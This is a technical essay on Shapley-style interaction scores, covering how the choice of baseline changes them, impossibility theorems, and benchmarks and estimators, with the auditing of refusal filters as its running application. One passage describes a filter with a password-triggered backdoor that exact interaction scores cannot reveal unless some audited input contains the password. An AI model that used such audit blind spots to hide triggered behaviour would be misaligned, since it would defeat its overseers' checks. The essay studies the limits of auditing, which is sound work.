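A baseline can make interaction scores depend on inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose two yes/no features, x1 and x2, always have the same value. One model computes x1 AND x2, another computes x1 OR x2, and a third copies x1. All three give the same output on every input that occurs. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, however, the pair's interaction score is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the copy. The scores differ only because the models give different outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

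Conditional masking avoids these inputs and gives all three models the same score. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output is 1 when at least one is known and 1/2 when neither is. The pair's score is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2.

Whether conditional masking is an improvement depends on who will use the model. If future inputs resemble the data, differences on other inputs do not matter much. But people deliberately send unusual requests to safety filters, and an AND filter would handle these quite differently from an OR filter. Conditional masking would hide the difference the auditor most needs to find.

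Conditional masking can also produce a nonzero interaction score for a model that has no interactions. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the example of the model x1 + x2 with the same two identical features. At (1, 1), interventional masking gives the pair an interaction score of 0, while conditional masking gives 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, so the difference can't be seen from single-feature scores alone.

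The correlation need not be perfect. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the scores for normally distributed features. With averages of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give these values at (1, 1):

| Masking | x1 + x2: each alone | x1 + x2: pair | x1·x2: each alone | x1·x2: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
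| Conditional | 1.9 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.1 |

Conditional masking gives the additive model a large negative interaction, −1.8, and the multiplicative model almost none. The negative score corrects for double counting, because each feature alone already predicts most of what the other would add. Interventional masking correctly gives the additive model no interaction, but the correlation still affects the multiplicative model's pair score, which is higher than the fixed-baseline score by exactly the covariance, 0.9.

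Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, distinguish interaction in the model from interaction in the data. In their example, the model x1 + x3 ignores x2, but x2 causes x3 and always equals it. If 0 and 1 are equally common, conditional masking gives the pair x2 and x3 a score of −1/2 at (1, 1, 1). The dummy axiom does not prevent this because it applies to the value function v, and x2 does affect v under conditional masking. Sivill and Flach propose treating features that interact in either way as a single player. This avoids dividing credit within the group, but it also leaves unmeasured how the group's members combine.

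An auditor should therefore not base a claim about the model on a conditional pair score alone. If the interventional score is near zero and the conditional score is large, the large score probably comes from correlation in the data. Oh likewise recommends reporting both scores when features are strongly correlated.

### Measured changes

Few studies measure how pair scores change with the baseline. Most comparisons of baselines cover only single features, and those that include interactions usually measure something slightly different.

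Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tested how much interaction remains after masking. They masked random patches in 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. For each masked image, they added up the absolute values of the Möbius coefficients, subtracted the total for white noise and divided by the total for the original image. A good baseline should remove the original interactions without creating new ones, and so produce a low ratio.

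| Masking | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average pixel value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The digits had more total interaction with black patches than without them. The average pixel value did best among the standard baselines on digits but worst on photographs, so a baseline that works on one dataset may fail on another. The learned baseline's low ratios are less surprising because Ren and colleagues trained it to suppress interactions.

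*TN-SHAP-G* compares three baselines on small molecular graphs from a mutagenicity dataset. The standard deviation of the masked outputs was about 0.2 when the average of the molecule's own nodes replaced masked nodes, and about 6.5 when every masked value was set to 1. The similarity between estimated and exact pair scores fell from 0.87 to 0.72. That similarity measures the estimator's accuracy, not how much the exact scores changed, but outputs that vary about 30 times as much must contain some much larger effects.

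Redrawing the background data can also change the scores. Oh recomputed the order-2 n-Shapley values of a random forest ten times for each of ten inputs, with a fresh sample of background rows each time. The scores of the truly interacting pairs varied by 31% of their average, and the rankings of pairs had a correlation of 0.77 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). The kind of masking stayed the same throughout, so this variation comes on top of any difference between kinds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also gives background sampling as a reason why repeated runs of single-feature methods can disagree.

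When Oh switched from interventional to conditional sampling, the rankings of single features changed considerably. For California housing, the new rankings had a correlation of only 0.47 to 0.58 with the original ones, and correlated features such as latitude and longitude changed the most. Yet the overall share of interaction in the explanations changed by at most 0.07, so a stable share is little evidence that the individual scores are stable.

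*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they define an absent feature. A zero baseline did best on a test that deletes features in order of importance, but its rankings did not align with those of versions that sample from the data. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, none of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, though the explanations made participants more confident. The study did not score pairs of features.

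### Is dependence on the baseline a fault?

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions computed against different baselines can disagree without either being wrong, because each baseline poses a different comparison. They call this disagreement without error and illustrate it with the product x1·x2. Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally against the baseline (0, 0) but gives it all to x2 against (1, 0). Their example answers the reasonable objection that a score measures the baseline if it moves from +1 to −1 when the baseline changes. A question such as "Why did the filter refuse this request?" always leaves unstated which other request this one is being compared with.

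The purpose of an explanation can determine the baseline. For cases where people act on whether a model's output is above or below a threshold, *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a baseline whose output is exactly that threshold. The scores then explain why the output for a given case is above or below it. For the product x1·x2 and a threshold of 0.25, one such baseline is (0.5, 0.5). The method scores single features, but the same reasoning applies to pairs. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

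Ren and colleagues argue that some baselines are incorrect, not just suited to different questions, because they make a simple model look complicated. Their example is the model w(x1 − 2)(x2 − 3) at the input (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), the pair scores w and each single feature scores 0. With (1, 1), the pair scores 6w and the single features score −4w and −3w. They regard the first description as correct and look for baselines that leave as few effects as possible.

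Simplicity is a sensible aim for someone who wants to recover the model's formula, but it doesn't make the other scores false. The effects −4w, −3w and +6w sum to −w, which matches the change in output from 2w at (1, 1) to w at (3, 4). Simplicity also cannot settle the choice for a single input, because using the input as its own baseline removes every effect and leaves nothing to explain. Ren and colleagues therefore have to learn their baselines across many inputs.

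The reply to the critic therefore holds if the person reporting the score states the baseline and doesn't present the result as *the* interaction between two features. "These phrases interact with a strength of 1" fails both conditions. A statement that meets them is "Compared with the same request about Christmas lights, the two changes raise the refusal score only together", which anyone can check by running four requests.

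A clearly stated baseline can still be unhelpful. A score computed against "Age: 0" is well defined, but it relies on a comparison no one needs. For a filter, a better baseline is usually a request that a user could have sent and that the filter should treat differently from the one being explained. If several such requests are plausible, the auditor should report the feature pair's score for each before averaging, because scores of +1 and −1 average to zero.

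## Proofs of what interaction scores cannot show

Some questions about a model cannot be answered from interaction scores, even with a well-chosen baseline. Two of these limits follow from simple arithmetic, and the others from published theorems.

### What masking and truncation leave out

Models with the same value function get the same scores from SII, BII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. With a fixed baseline, the value function depends only on the model's outputs for masked versions of one input. A request with 11 phrases has 2^11 = 2,048 such versions, counting the full request and the blank one. Two filters that agree on all of them get the same scores for that request, even if they differ on every other input.

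Suppose one filter refuses any request that contains both "strangle" and "a person". Another does the same, except that it allows any request that contains a secret password. If neither the audited request nor the baseline contains the password, the auditor can compute every score exactly and still not detect the backdoor. Averaging over a baseline distribution includes more inputs, but the backdoor can affect the scores only if at least one of those inputs contains the password.

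Truncation also discards information about the masked inputs. At order 2, a report on 11 phrases contains 11 single scores and 55 pair scores. With the output at the baseline, that makes 67 numbers to summarize 2,048 outputs. Each score is a weighted sum of those outputs, so there are at least 1,981 independent ways to change the outputs without changing any of the 67 numbers.

Symmetry shows which outputs the report can't determine. If the 67 numbers determined the output on one masked request that keeps three phrases, they would determine it on all 165 such requests, because the index treats the phrases alike. Those 165 outputs can vary independently, so 67 weighted sums cannot determine them all. The same argument works for every request that keeps three to eight phrases, or 1,914 of the 2,048 requests. For any one of these, two value functions can have identical order-2 reports but different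 outputs. Scoring groups of every size removes the problem, but the report then has 2,048 numbers, as many as there are requests, so it is no longer a summary.

A model's input encoding can impose a similar limit. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Representable but Unlearned*, studied models that predict how well short double-stranded RNA molecules silence a gene. Their test panel combined 15 chemical versions of one strand with 11 of the other, giving 165 molecules and 140 interactions, computed as discrete derivatives. Preprocessing reduced the molecules to 90 distinct inputs, so the predicted interactions could vary in only 72 independent directions. The encoding did not force any single interaction to be zero, but no model using it could match all the measured interactions. An interaction score can therefore describe such a model correctly and still be wrong about the chemistry.

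### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user who sees only single-feature scores can tell how a model behaves near the input. They treat this as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis might be that the output rises as a feature increases slightly, and the alternative that it falls. The user may apply any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

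Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability 0.3 gets a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Random guessing therefore always gives a specificity of 1 minus the sensitivity, and the theorem says that no rule does better:

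specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete (efficient) and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The linearity and dummy axioms used earlier imply this property, so the theorem covers Shapley values (with interventional or fixed-baseline masking) and Integrated Gradients.

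In the one-feature examples below, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and each model is linear between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the input | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling near the input | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Completeness forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is zero for all three models. The general proof builds such models to order:

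1. Choose any behavior near the input and any target score for the feature.
2. Let the model follow that behavior near the input and continue as a straight line further out.
3. Adjust the slope of that line. This changes the average output over the baseline but nothing near the input, so some slope produces the target score.
4. Do this for each feature in question and add the functions together. By linearity, each feature keeps its own score.

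Two models with opposite behavior near the input can therefore have identical scores. If the user's rule rejects with probability p given those scores, its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p, which proves the bound.

The proof requires a baseline that puts some weight outside the neighborhood in question and a class of models rich enough to contain the constructed functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof still works when the models' slopes are bounded.

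The ordinary gradient does distinguish the three models in the table, since their slopes at the input are 1, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it detects sensitivity to small enough changes in the input. How small the changes must be depends on the model, so a guarantee for a whole class of models also needs a limit on how quickly their slopes can change.

### Tests on trained networks

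A worst-case theorem does not establish whether ordinary training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. This gave them the ground truth on whether increasing the feature raises the output more than decreasing it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

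They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution scores, using 40 cut-offs, and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate as an ROC curve. For SHAP (the standard software implementation of Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, the curves lay close to the diagonal, which represents chance performance, in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

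Part of the failure on the first question probably comes from the test's assumption that a high score means increasing the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. A below-average income with a positive weight therefore gets a negative score, even though raising it would raise the output. Dividing the score by that difference would recover the weight. The same sign problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline, which was the average value in the tables, than with each feature's minimum as the baseline. A feature can't lie below its minimum, so with that baseline the score never has the wrong sign in a linear model.

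The same distinction matters for a result about very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues take the functions f(x) = a·x^n − x, with a fixed n of at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. If the baseline has mean 0 and the average of x^n over it is m, then

score = a(1 − m) − 1, slope = n·a − 1.

For m between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs whenever a lies between 1/2 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time. The proof assumes the mean of 0 without stating it, and the result fails without that assumption. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

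A user who knows n and m can still solve for a and work out the slope from the score. With n = 2 and m = 3/4, a score of −0.5 means that a = 2 and the slope is +3. But the user cannot read the direction of the effect from the score's sign alone.

### What carries over to interaction scores

Adding pair scores does not help answer the questions above. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, so every pair and larger group scores zero with a fixed baseline or interventional masking. The models also have the same single-feature scores under SII, BII, n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. Two models with opposite behavior near the input therefore produce identical interaction reports, and the same bound applies.

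An appendix to the paper extends the theorem to several features, but only when the local behavior is a sum of one-feature behaviors. This condition rules out any local interaction, so the extension can't show whether a pair score reveals one, though a short separate argument can.

Suppose two features go from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1). The pair score and both single scores depend only on the model's outputs at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose also that, near the input, one model computes 1 + 5(x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) and another computes 1 − 5(x1 − 1)(x2 − 1). Both output 1 at the input, and both can output 0 at the other three corners. If they do, the pair scores 1 and each single feature scores 0 in both models. But raising both features by 0.2 from the input raises the first model's output by 0.2 and lowers the second's by the same amount.

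We can choose a function's corner values and its local interaction independently, so any pair score is compatible with any local interaction. The calculation at the end of the proof then gives the same bound for tests about local interactions, provided the class of models contains such functions. IH does use inputs near (1, 1), but changes elsewhere on its path can offset their contribution.

Accounting claims still hold, and so do counterfactual claims about masking if the report includes enough scores to recover the relevant output. The theorem casts doubt on counterfactual claims about other changes, such as a slightly higher dose. It requires features with a range of values, so it doesn't directly cover features that are only ever present or absent. The password example illustrates the equivalent problem for words.

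### The three-way XOR

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that using a single signed number for each pair of features mixes up different kinds of cooperation. Their example is a three-way XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its three on/off features are on. They mask a feature by setting it to on or off at random, with equal probability.

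Knowing only one or two of the features then gives no information about the output, so v(S) is 1/2 unless all three are kept. Apart from the constant 1/2, the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is the triple's, which is +1/2 if the true output is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. By their theorem, SII turns this coefficient into pair scores of +1/4 or −1/4, while Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair zero.

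The zero is correct only if the order of explanation is at least three. At order 2, the formulas given earlier produce nonzero pair scores for these two indices as well. The result also depends on the baseline. The table shows the pair scores at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.

| Index | Random baseline | All-zero baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SII and BII | 1/4 | 0 |
| n-Shapley and Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
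| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1/6 | −2/3 |
| All three efficient indices, order 3 | 0 | −2 |

With an all-zero baseline, SII misses the interaction and the order-3 indices detect it. The theorem therefore applies to a particular combination of model and baseline, and Aghilar and colleagues say that it is not a universal impossibility.

In that setting, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap at order 2 with the random baseline give each feature of the XOR −1/12 and each pair 1/4. A model without any three-way effect gets the same report if it outputs 1/2, 5/12, 7/12 and 1 when zero, one, two and three features are kept. An auditor couldn't tell from this report whether two features reveal anything about the output. An order-3 report distinguishes the models because it gives the triple 1/2 in the XOR and 0 in the other model.

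Aghilar and colleagues propose a different remedy, which gives each feature three numbers. For each context, they measure the reduction in the model's expected error from learning the feature. The smallest reduction is the feature's unique contribution. Redundancy is the reduction in the empty context minus the smallest one, and synergy is the largest reduction minus the one in the empty context. Each feature of the XOR gets (0, 0, 1/2), which correctly shows that it is useful only in combination with other features. But a feature in a two-way XOR gets the same three numbers, so they don't show how many other features it must be combined with.

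They report that their measure picked up to 411 times more signal than the pair scores in tests on trained networks. The theorem does not explain a ratio that large, since a synergy of 1/2 is only twice a pair score of 1/4.

### Collinear features and retraining

The limits so far concern one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens when someone retrains it. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of each feature's Shapley value, and define three properties:

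- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of efficiency.

When two features are strongly correlated, a trained model can often rely on either. Suppose income scores higher than debt ratio in one trained model and lower in another. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

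The proof assumes that retraining can reverse the order of two features' importance, but how often this happens has to be measured. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumor size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between 50 retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order differed in only 2%. Frequent reversals thus require features that are about equally important as well as correlated. Two experiments in the paper gave conflicting results on how close the importance must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, one found reversals in 48% of comparisons and the other found none.

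Their solution is to average the scores over many retrained models and report near-equal features as tied. For the two size measures, averaging 25 models still left a reversal rate of 30%. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they probably had just one such average and no other to compare it with.

Caraker and colleagues also conclude that a fairness audit based on these scores can be no more reliable than a coin flip. That holds for conclusions about a training procedure. An auditor who examines one deployed model doesn't need the scores to stay the same across retrained models, because those models may rely on different features, and faithful scores should then differ. The problem arises when the company retrains its filter and keeps using the old audit.

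The theorem is about single features, but the argument also works for pairs. If training can swap the roles of two correlated features, it can also swap their interactions with any third feature, so the ranking of those pairs can reverse. A pair score may even change sign, since the AND and OR models in the section on baselines fit the same data equally well but have pair scores of opposite sign.

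### When extra structure helps

These worst-case results show that a misleading model exists, but a real model may have a simpler structure that rules out the problem. For example, the counting limit disappears if no effect in v involves more than two features. An order-2 report from n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap then contains the exact Möbius coefficients, so 67 numbers determine all 2,048 outputs. If only a few groups of features interact, as researchers have reported for some language models, the report can be even shorter.

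This reply is right only about masked inputs. The models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct have no interactions, so they pass any test for low-order effects, but their scores still mislead about behavior near the input. Ruling them out requires an assumption about how the model being explained behaves between and beyond the masked inputs, such as that it is linear or belongs to a known family like a·x^n − x. An assumption that strong is hard to justify for a neural network.

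An auditor can check the low-order structure directly by taking masked requests that weren't used to compute the scores, adding up the scores for each request, and comparing the sums with the model's outputs. If the sums were badly wrong for more than 1% of masked requests, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. But random masks remove about half of the phrases, so they rarely test nearly complete requests, which is where the Faith-Shap scores for the ten-feature conjunction went wrong. With 11 phrases, only 66 requests have one or two phrases masked, so the auditor can run them all.

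The discrete derivative for three features is a sharper test of whether v has effects above order 2. It is zero for every triple in every context exactly when v has no such effects, and each value takes eight runs of the model. One clearly nonzero value shows that v has such effects and identifies three phrases whose joint effect a pair report misrepresents. A sample of zeros makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that v has none for the baseline used.

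Stability under retraining needs a different check, because querying one model, however often, cannot show what another would do. Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models and dividing the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they treat the order of the two features as unreliable. The same test can compare two pair scores or check whether one pair score differs from zero. Caraker and colleagues also prove that the number of models needed to certify an order grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the gap between the scores, so near-ties require many models.

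## Tests on models whose interactions are known

An interaction score can mislead an auditor if the software estimates the index badly. Exact values require the model's output on every masked input, so the software may have to estimate them. A score can also mislead if the index, even when computed exactly, doesn't measure the interaction the auditor is looking for. In the ten-feature conjunction, the only effect involves all ten features, yet every pair has an exact SII of 1/9. Software that computes these values correctly therefore reports 45 pair interactions in a model with no separate pair effects.

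Estimation tests compare the software's scores with the exact values of the same index. Recovery tests compare them with interactions that researchers planted in the data or the model. Benchmarks often do both, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### Planted interactions and Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues tested whether Integrated Hessians (IH) identifies the feature pairs that interact in synthetic data. They drew ten independent features from a standard normal distribution and chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs at random. The label was a weighted sum of one function applied to each chosen pair, with random weights that summed to 1. The function was either the product, the maximum, the minimum, the hyperbolic tangent of the sum or the cosine of the sum. They trained a small ReLU network, which explained over 99% of the variance in the label.

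To score the methods, Janizek and colleagues adapted remove-and-retrain, a benchmark for single-feature attributions. The original deletes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much worse it performs. Deleting a pair of features would remove their individual effects as well as their interaction. In x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3·x4, for example, deleting x1 and x2 does more damage than deleting x3 and x4, although only x3 and x4 interact. They therefore kept the features and multiplied the pair's interaction term in the label by random noise. The error should rise fastest for a method that ranks the largest interaction terms first.

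In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Janizek and colleagues reported that IH beat all four heuristic methods on all five functions and tied with sampled estimates of SII and Shapley-Taylor. In the text of their 2020 preprint, they had written that IH outperformed every existing method, but in a figure caption they made an exception for the estimated SII, which is consistent with the journal result.

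The tie is expected because no term in the label involves more than two features. If the network has learned the label, the exact SII and Shapley-Taylor scores are therefore the same for each pair. For products, IH gives each pair half that score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The benchmark therefore can't help anyone choose between these indices, and it can't detect that IH assigns the other half of each product to single features.

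A test that separated the indices would need planted effects among at least three features, and the tester would have to decide in advance which pair scores are correct. For example, SII and Shapley-Taylor give different scores to the pairs in the ten-feature conjunction, and the planted rule does not determine which scores are right. The result of such a recovery test therefore depends on which axioms the tester accepts.

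The benchmark also measures the wrong quantity for four of its five functions, all except the product, which is a pure interaction. Adding noise to any of the other four terms also destroys what each feature contributes alone. For example, max(x1, x2) equals 3 at (3, 0.1), but with a baseline of zero the interaction is only 3 − 3 − 0.1 + 0 = −0.1. A method that correctly ranks this pair low does worse on the benchmark than one that ranks it high.

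### What the choice of baseline did to the benchmark

Janizek and colleagues repeated the product test with four baselines: each feature's minimum, one random point, an average over random points, and an average over the training data. Both averages did better than either single baseline, and the average over the training data did best.

This happens because, with equal weights, the score of a pair is proportional to (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2), where b1 and b2 are the baseline values. Suppose one pair has both features at −2 and another has both at 1. Their planted terms are 4 and 1, but with a baseline at the minimum of −3, their scores are proportional to 1 and 16, so the pair with the smaller term gets the larger score. Averaging the score over baselines from the training data removes the problem. The features are independent and average zero, so the average of (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2) is exactly x1·x2.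 Real data rarely have such convenient averages, so the result does not show that training data are the best baseline elsewhere.

### Rank correlations and randomized networks

In a more direct test, also reported in the preprint, Janizek and colleagues built two labels from five Gaussian features, one by adding all the pairwise products and the other from pairwise minima and maxima. They measured how well each method's ranking of the pairs correlated with the true ranking, and IH consistently did best.

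For the products, however, exact SII and IH rank the pairs identically if they use the same baseline and the network has learned the label. Any advantage of IH over SII must come from sampling error, a different baseline or the network's mistakes. With a fixed baseline, five features have 32 masked inputs and ten have 1,024, so SII could have been computed exactly in both experiments, which would have kept estimation error out of the test of recovery.

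Janizek and colleagues also tested whether IH scores depend on what the network has learned. They trained a network on a weighted sum of ten pairwise products and compared its IH scores with those of two other networks, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases, so IH passed. The test is easy to pass, though, because a method that reversed the sign of every IH score would also have passed.

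### ArchDetect

One of the heuristic methods that IH beat was ArchDetect, the detection step of Archipelago, by Tsang and others. ArchDetect computes a pair's discrete derivative twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them masked. It then averages the squares of the two values.

ArchDetect's squaring loses the sign of an interaction, but it stops opposite interactions from cancelling. In the three-feature majority game, SII, BII and Faith-Shap all give every pair zero, while ArchDetect gives 1. The planted labels contain no such reversals, so this property could not help ArchDetect on the benchmark. The formula also divides each derivative by a step size for each feature. If those steps are the distances from baseline to input, a term w·x1·x2 scores w² regardless of the size of x1 and x2, whereas the benchmark favors ranking by the size of w·x1·x2. Some of ArchDetect's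 shortfall may therefore come from measuring a different quantity.

Tsang and others compared IH with another part of Archipelago, ArchAttribute, which scores whole groups of features. Janizek and colleagues reject that comparison because ArchAttribute measures a group's total contribution, v(S) − v(∅), including its features' individual effects. They are right that total contribution and interaction differ. For x1 + x2, with both features going from 0 to 1, the group contributes 2 and the interaction is 0. Neither comparison shows which method is better at finding interactions that change sign with context.

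### How software estimates the scores

Most software estimates interactions from a sample of masked inputs, and the main estimators differ in how much information they get from each run of the model.

Permutation sampling uses the random feature orders that define SII and Shapley-Taylor. For SII, it draws an order and computes the discrete derivative of each pair of adjacent features, with the preceding features as the context. With 15 words, one order requires about 30 model runs and updates 14 of the 105 pairs. For Shapley-Taylor, each order updates every pair but requires about 120 runs.

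The usual way to estimate Faith-Shap is to sample masked inputs with probabilities proportional to the index's weights, then use regression to fit the single-feature and pair scores to the model's outputs. Every model run then helps to estimate every score.

SHAP-IQ gets the same benefit for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that each such score is a weighted sum of outputs:

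score of S = sum over all T of γ(|T|, |T ∩ S|) · [ v(T) − v(∅) ].

The weight γ depends only on the size of T and how many members of S it contains, so one run can update every score. SHAP-IQ computes the terms for the smallest and largest sets exactly if the budget allows, samples the rest and divides each sampled term by its probability of being sampled. The estimates are correct on average. With K samples, the probability of an error above ε is at most σ²/(K·ε²), where σ² is the variance of one sampled term. Halving ε with the same guarantee requires four times as many samples.

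The disadvantage of SHAP-IQ is that its variance σ² can be large. Permutation sampling subtracts similar outputs from each other before averaging, which cancels whatever they have in common. SHAP-IQ subtracts only v(∅) from each output, so the rest of what they have in common cancels only when many samples are averaged.

### The cost of Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues counted how many runs each index needed before the average squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001. They explained the predictions of BERT, a language model, on 50 film reviews of 15 words each, and computed the exact scores from all 32,768 masked versions of each review. They also tested a tree-based model on bank marketing data with 17 features.

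| Index | Estimator | Runs, film reviews | Runs, bank data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | Regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | Permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap also did best at identifying the ten strongest pairs. But Tsai and colleagues compared each index's estimates with its own exact values, so these results show how well each index can be estimated, not whether it correctly describes the model's interactions.

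The comparison changes the estimator as well as the index. The regression included a penalty that pushes small scores toward zero, which helps when most pairs hardly interact. The table therefore can't show how much of the saving comes from Faith-Shap and how much from the regression.

An average squared error of 0.001 means a typical error of about 0.03 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. In five example reviews, Tsai and colleagues report top pair scores between 0.28 and 0.82 in absolute size, too large for such an error to obscure. But it could easily change the sign of a score of 0.02, so an auditor who cares about weak interactions needs a stricter error threshold.

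### Exact and approximate methods in 2026

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the exact calculation of Faith-Shap. Earlier software built a table with a row and a column for every masked input, or about a trillion entries for 20 features. Kim and Lee use the fact that each Faith-Shap score is a Möbius coefficient plus a correction whose weights depend only on the sizes of the sets involved. Their algorithm processes one feature at a time and keeps two running counts, using a compact format from physics called a tensor train. It handled 20 features in under ten seconds and ran up to 85 times faster than the exact mode of the SHAP-IQ software.

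Those seconds do not include the time needed to run the model. Twenty features give 1,048,576 masked inputs, which would take about three hours at 10 milliseconds each. *TT-FSI* is therefore most useful for checking other estimators and for models that run quickly.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, reduce the number of runs instead. Their method, ProxySHAP, fits a set of decision trees to a sample of masked outputs. It computes the exact interaction scores of the trees, which stand in for the model. An optional correction uses SHAP-IQ's estimator to score the difference between the model and the trees. Linearity justifies adding the two results:

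score for v = score for the trees + score for (v − trees).

ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ (a regression method) and ProxySPEX (an earlier proxy method) on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and molecules. Thies and colleagues divided each squared error by the size of the exact scores, which keeps an index from looking more accurate just because its scores are small. Many of the tabular models were sets of decision trees, which could favor a tree proxy like ProxySHAP's, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on neural networks.

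Thies and colleagues ran some of their tests on games with randomly chosen Möbius coefficients. These games contain planted interactions, but the tests compared the estimates with exact SII and BII scores computed from the coefficients. As in the conjunction example, success therefore shows that the estimates are accurate, not that the pair scores reveal the planted groups.

The correction does not always help. For SII scores of groups of k ≥ 2 features, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of samples, where n is the total number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than n^(k−1). In tests on an image-and-text model with about 60 to 72 features, the correction made the calculation roughly ten times slower without improving the explanations.

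Leaving out the correction also has a drawback, because a pair then scores exactly zero if its two features never occur on the same path through a tree. An auditor who sees a zero for two phrases should check whether the trees ever used both. If they didn't, the zero may only mean that the trees failed to capture the interaction, and a few direct measurements of the pair's discrete derivative would be better evidence.

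### Good fit, poor pair scores

A proxy can reproduce the masked outputs well and still give poor pair scores, as in the *TN-SHAP-G* test of three baselines on small molecules, mentioned earlier. The proxy there is a network of small tables of numbers, linked in the same pattern as the atoms. Each row below covers 30 molecules of at most 20 atoms each and compares the estimates with the exact scores for that row's baseline.

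| Stand-in for masked atoms | Single scores: similarity | Pair scores: similarity | Fit to masked outputs (R²) | Standard deviation of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the molecule's atoms | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.20 |
| All zeros | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.24 |
| All ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 0.991 | 6.45 |

The similarity is a cosine, which equals 1 when the estimated scores are proportional to the exact ones. The single scores stayed accurate throughout. The pair scores were least accurate under the all-ones baseline, which also gave the best fit to masked outputs.

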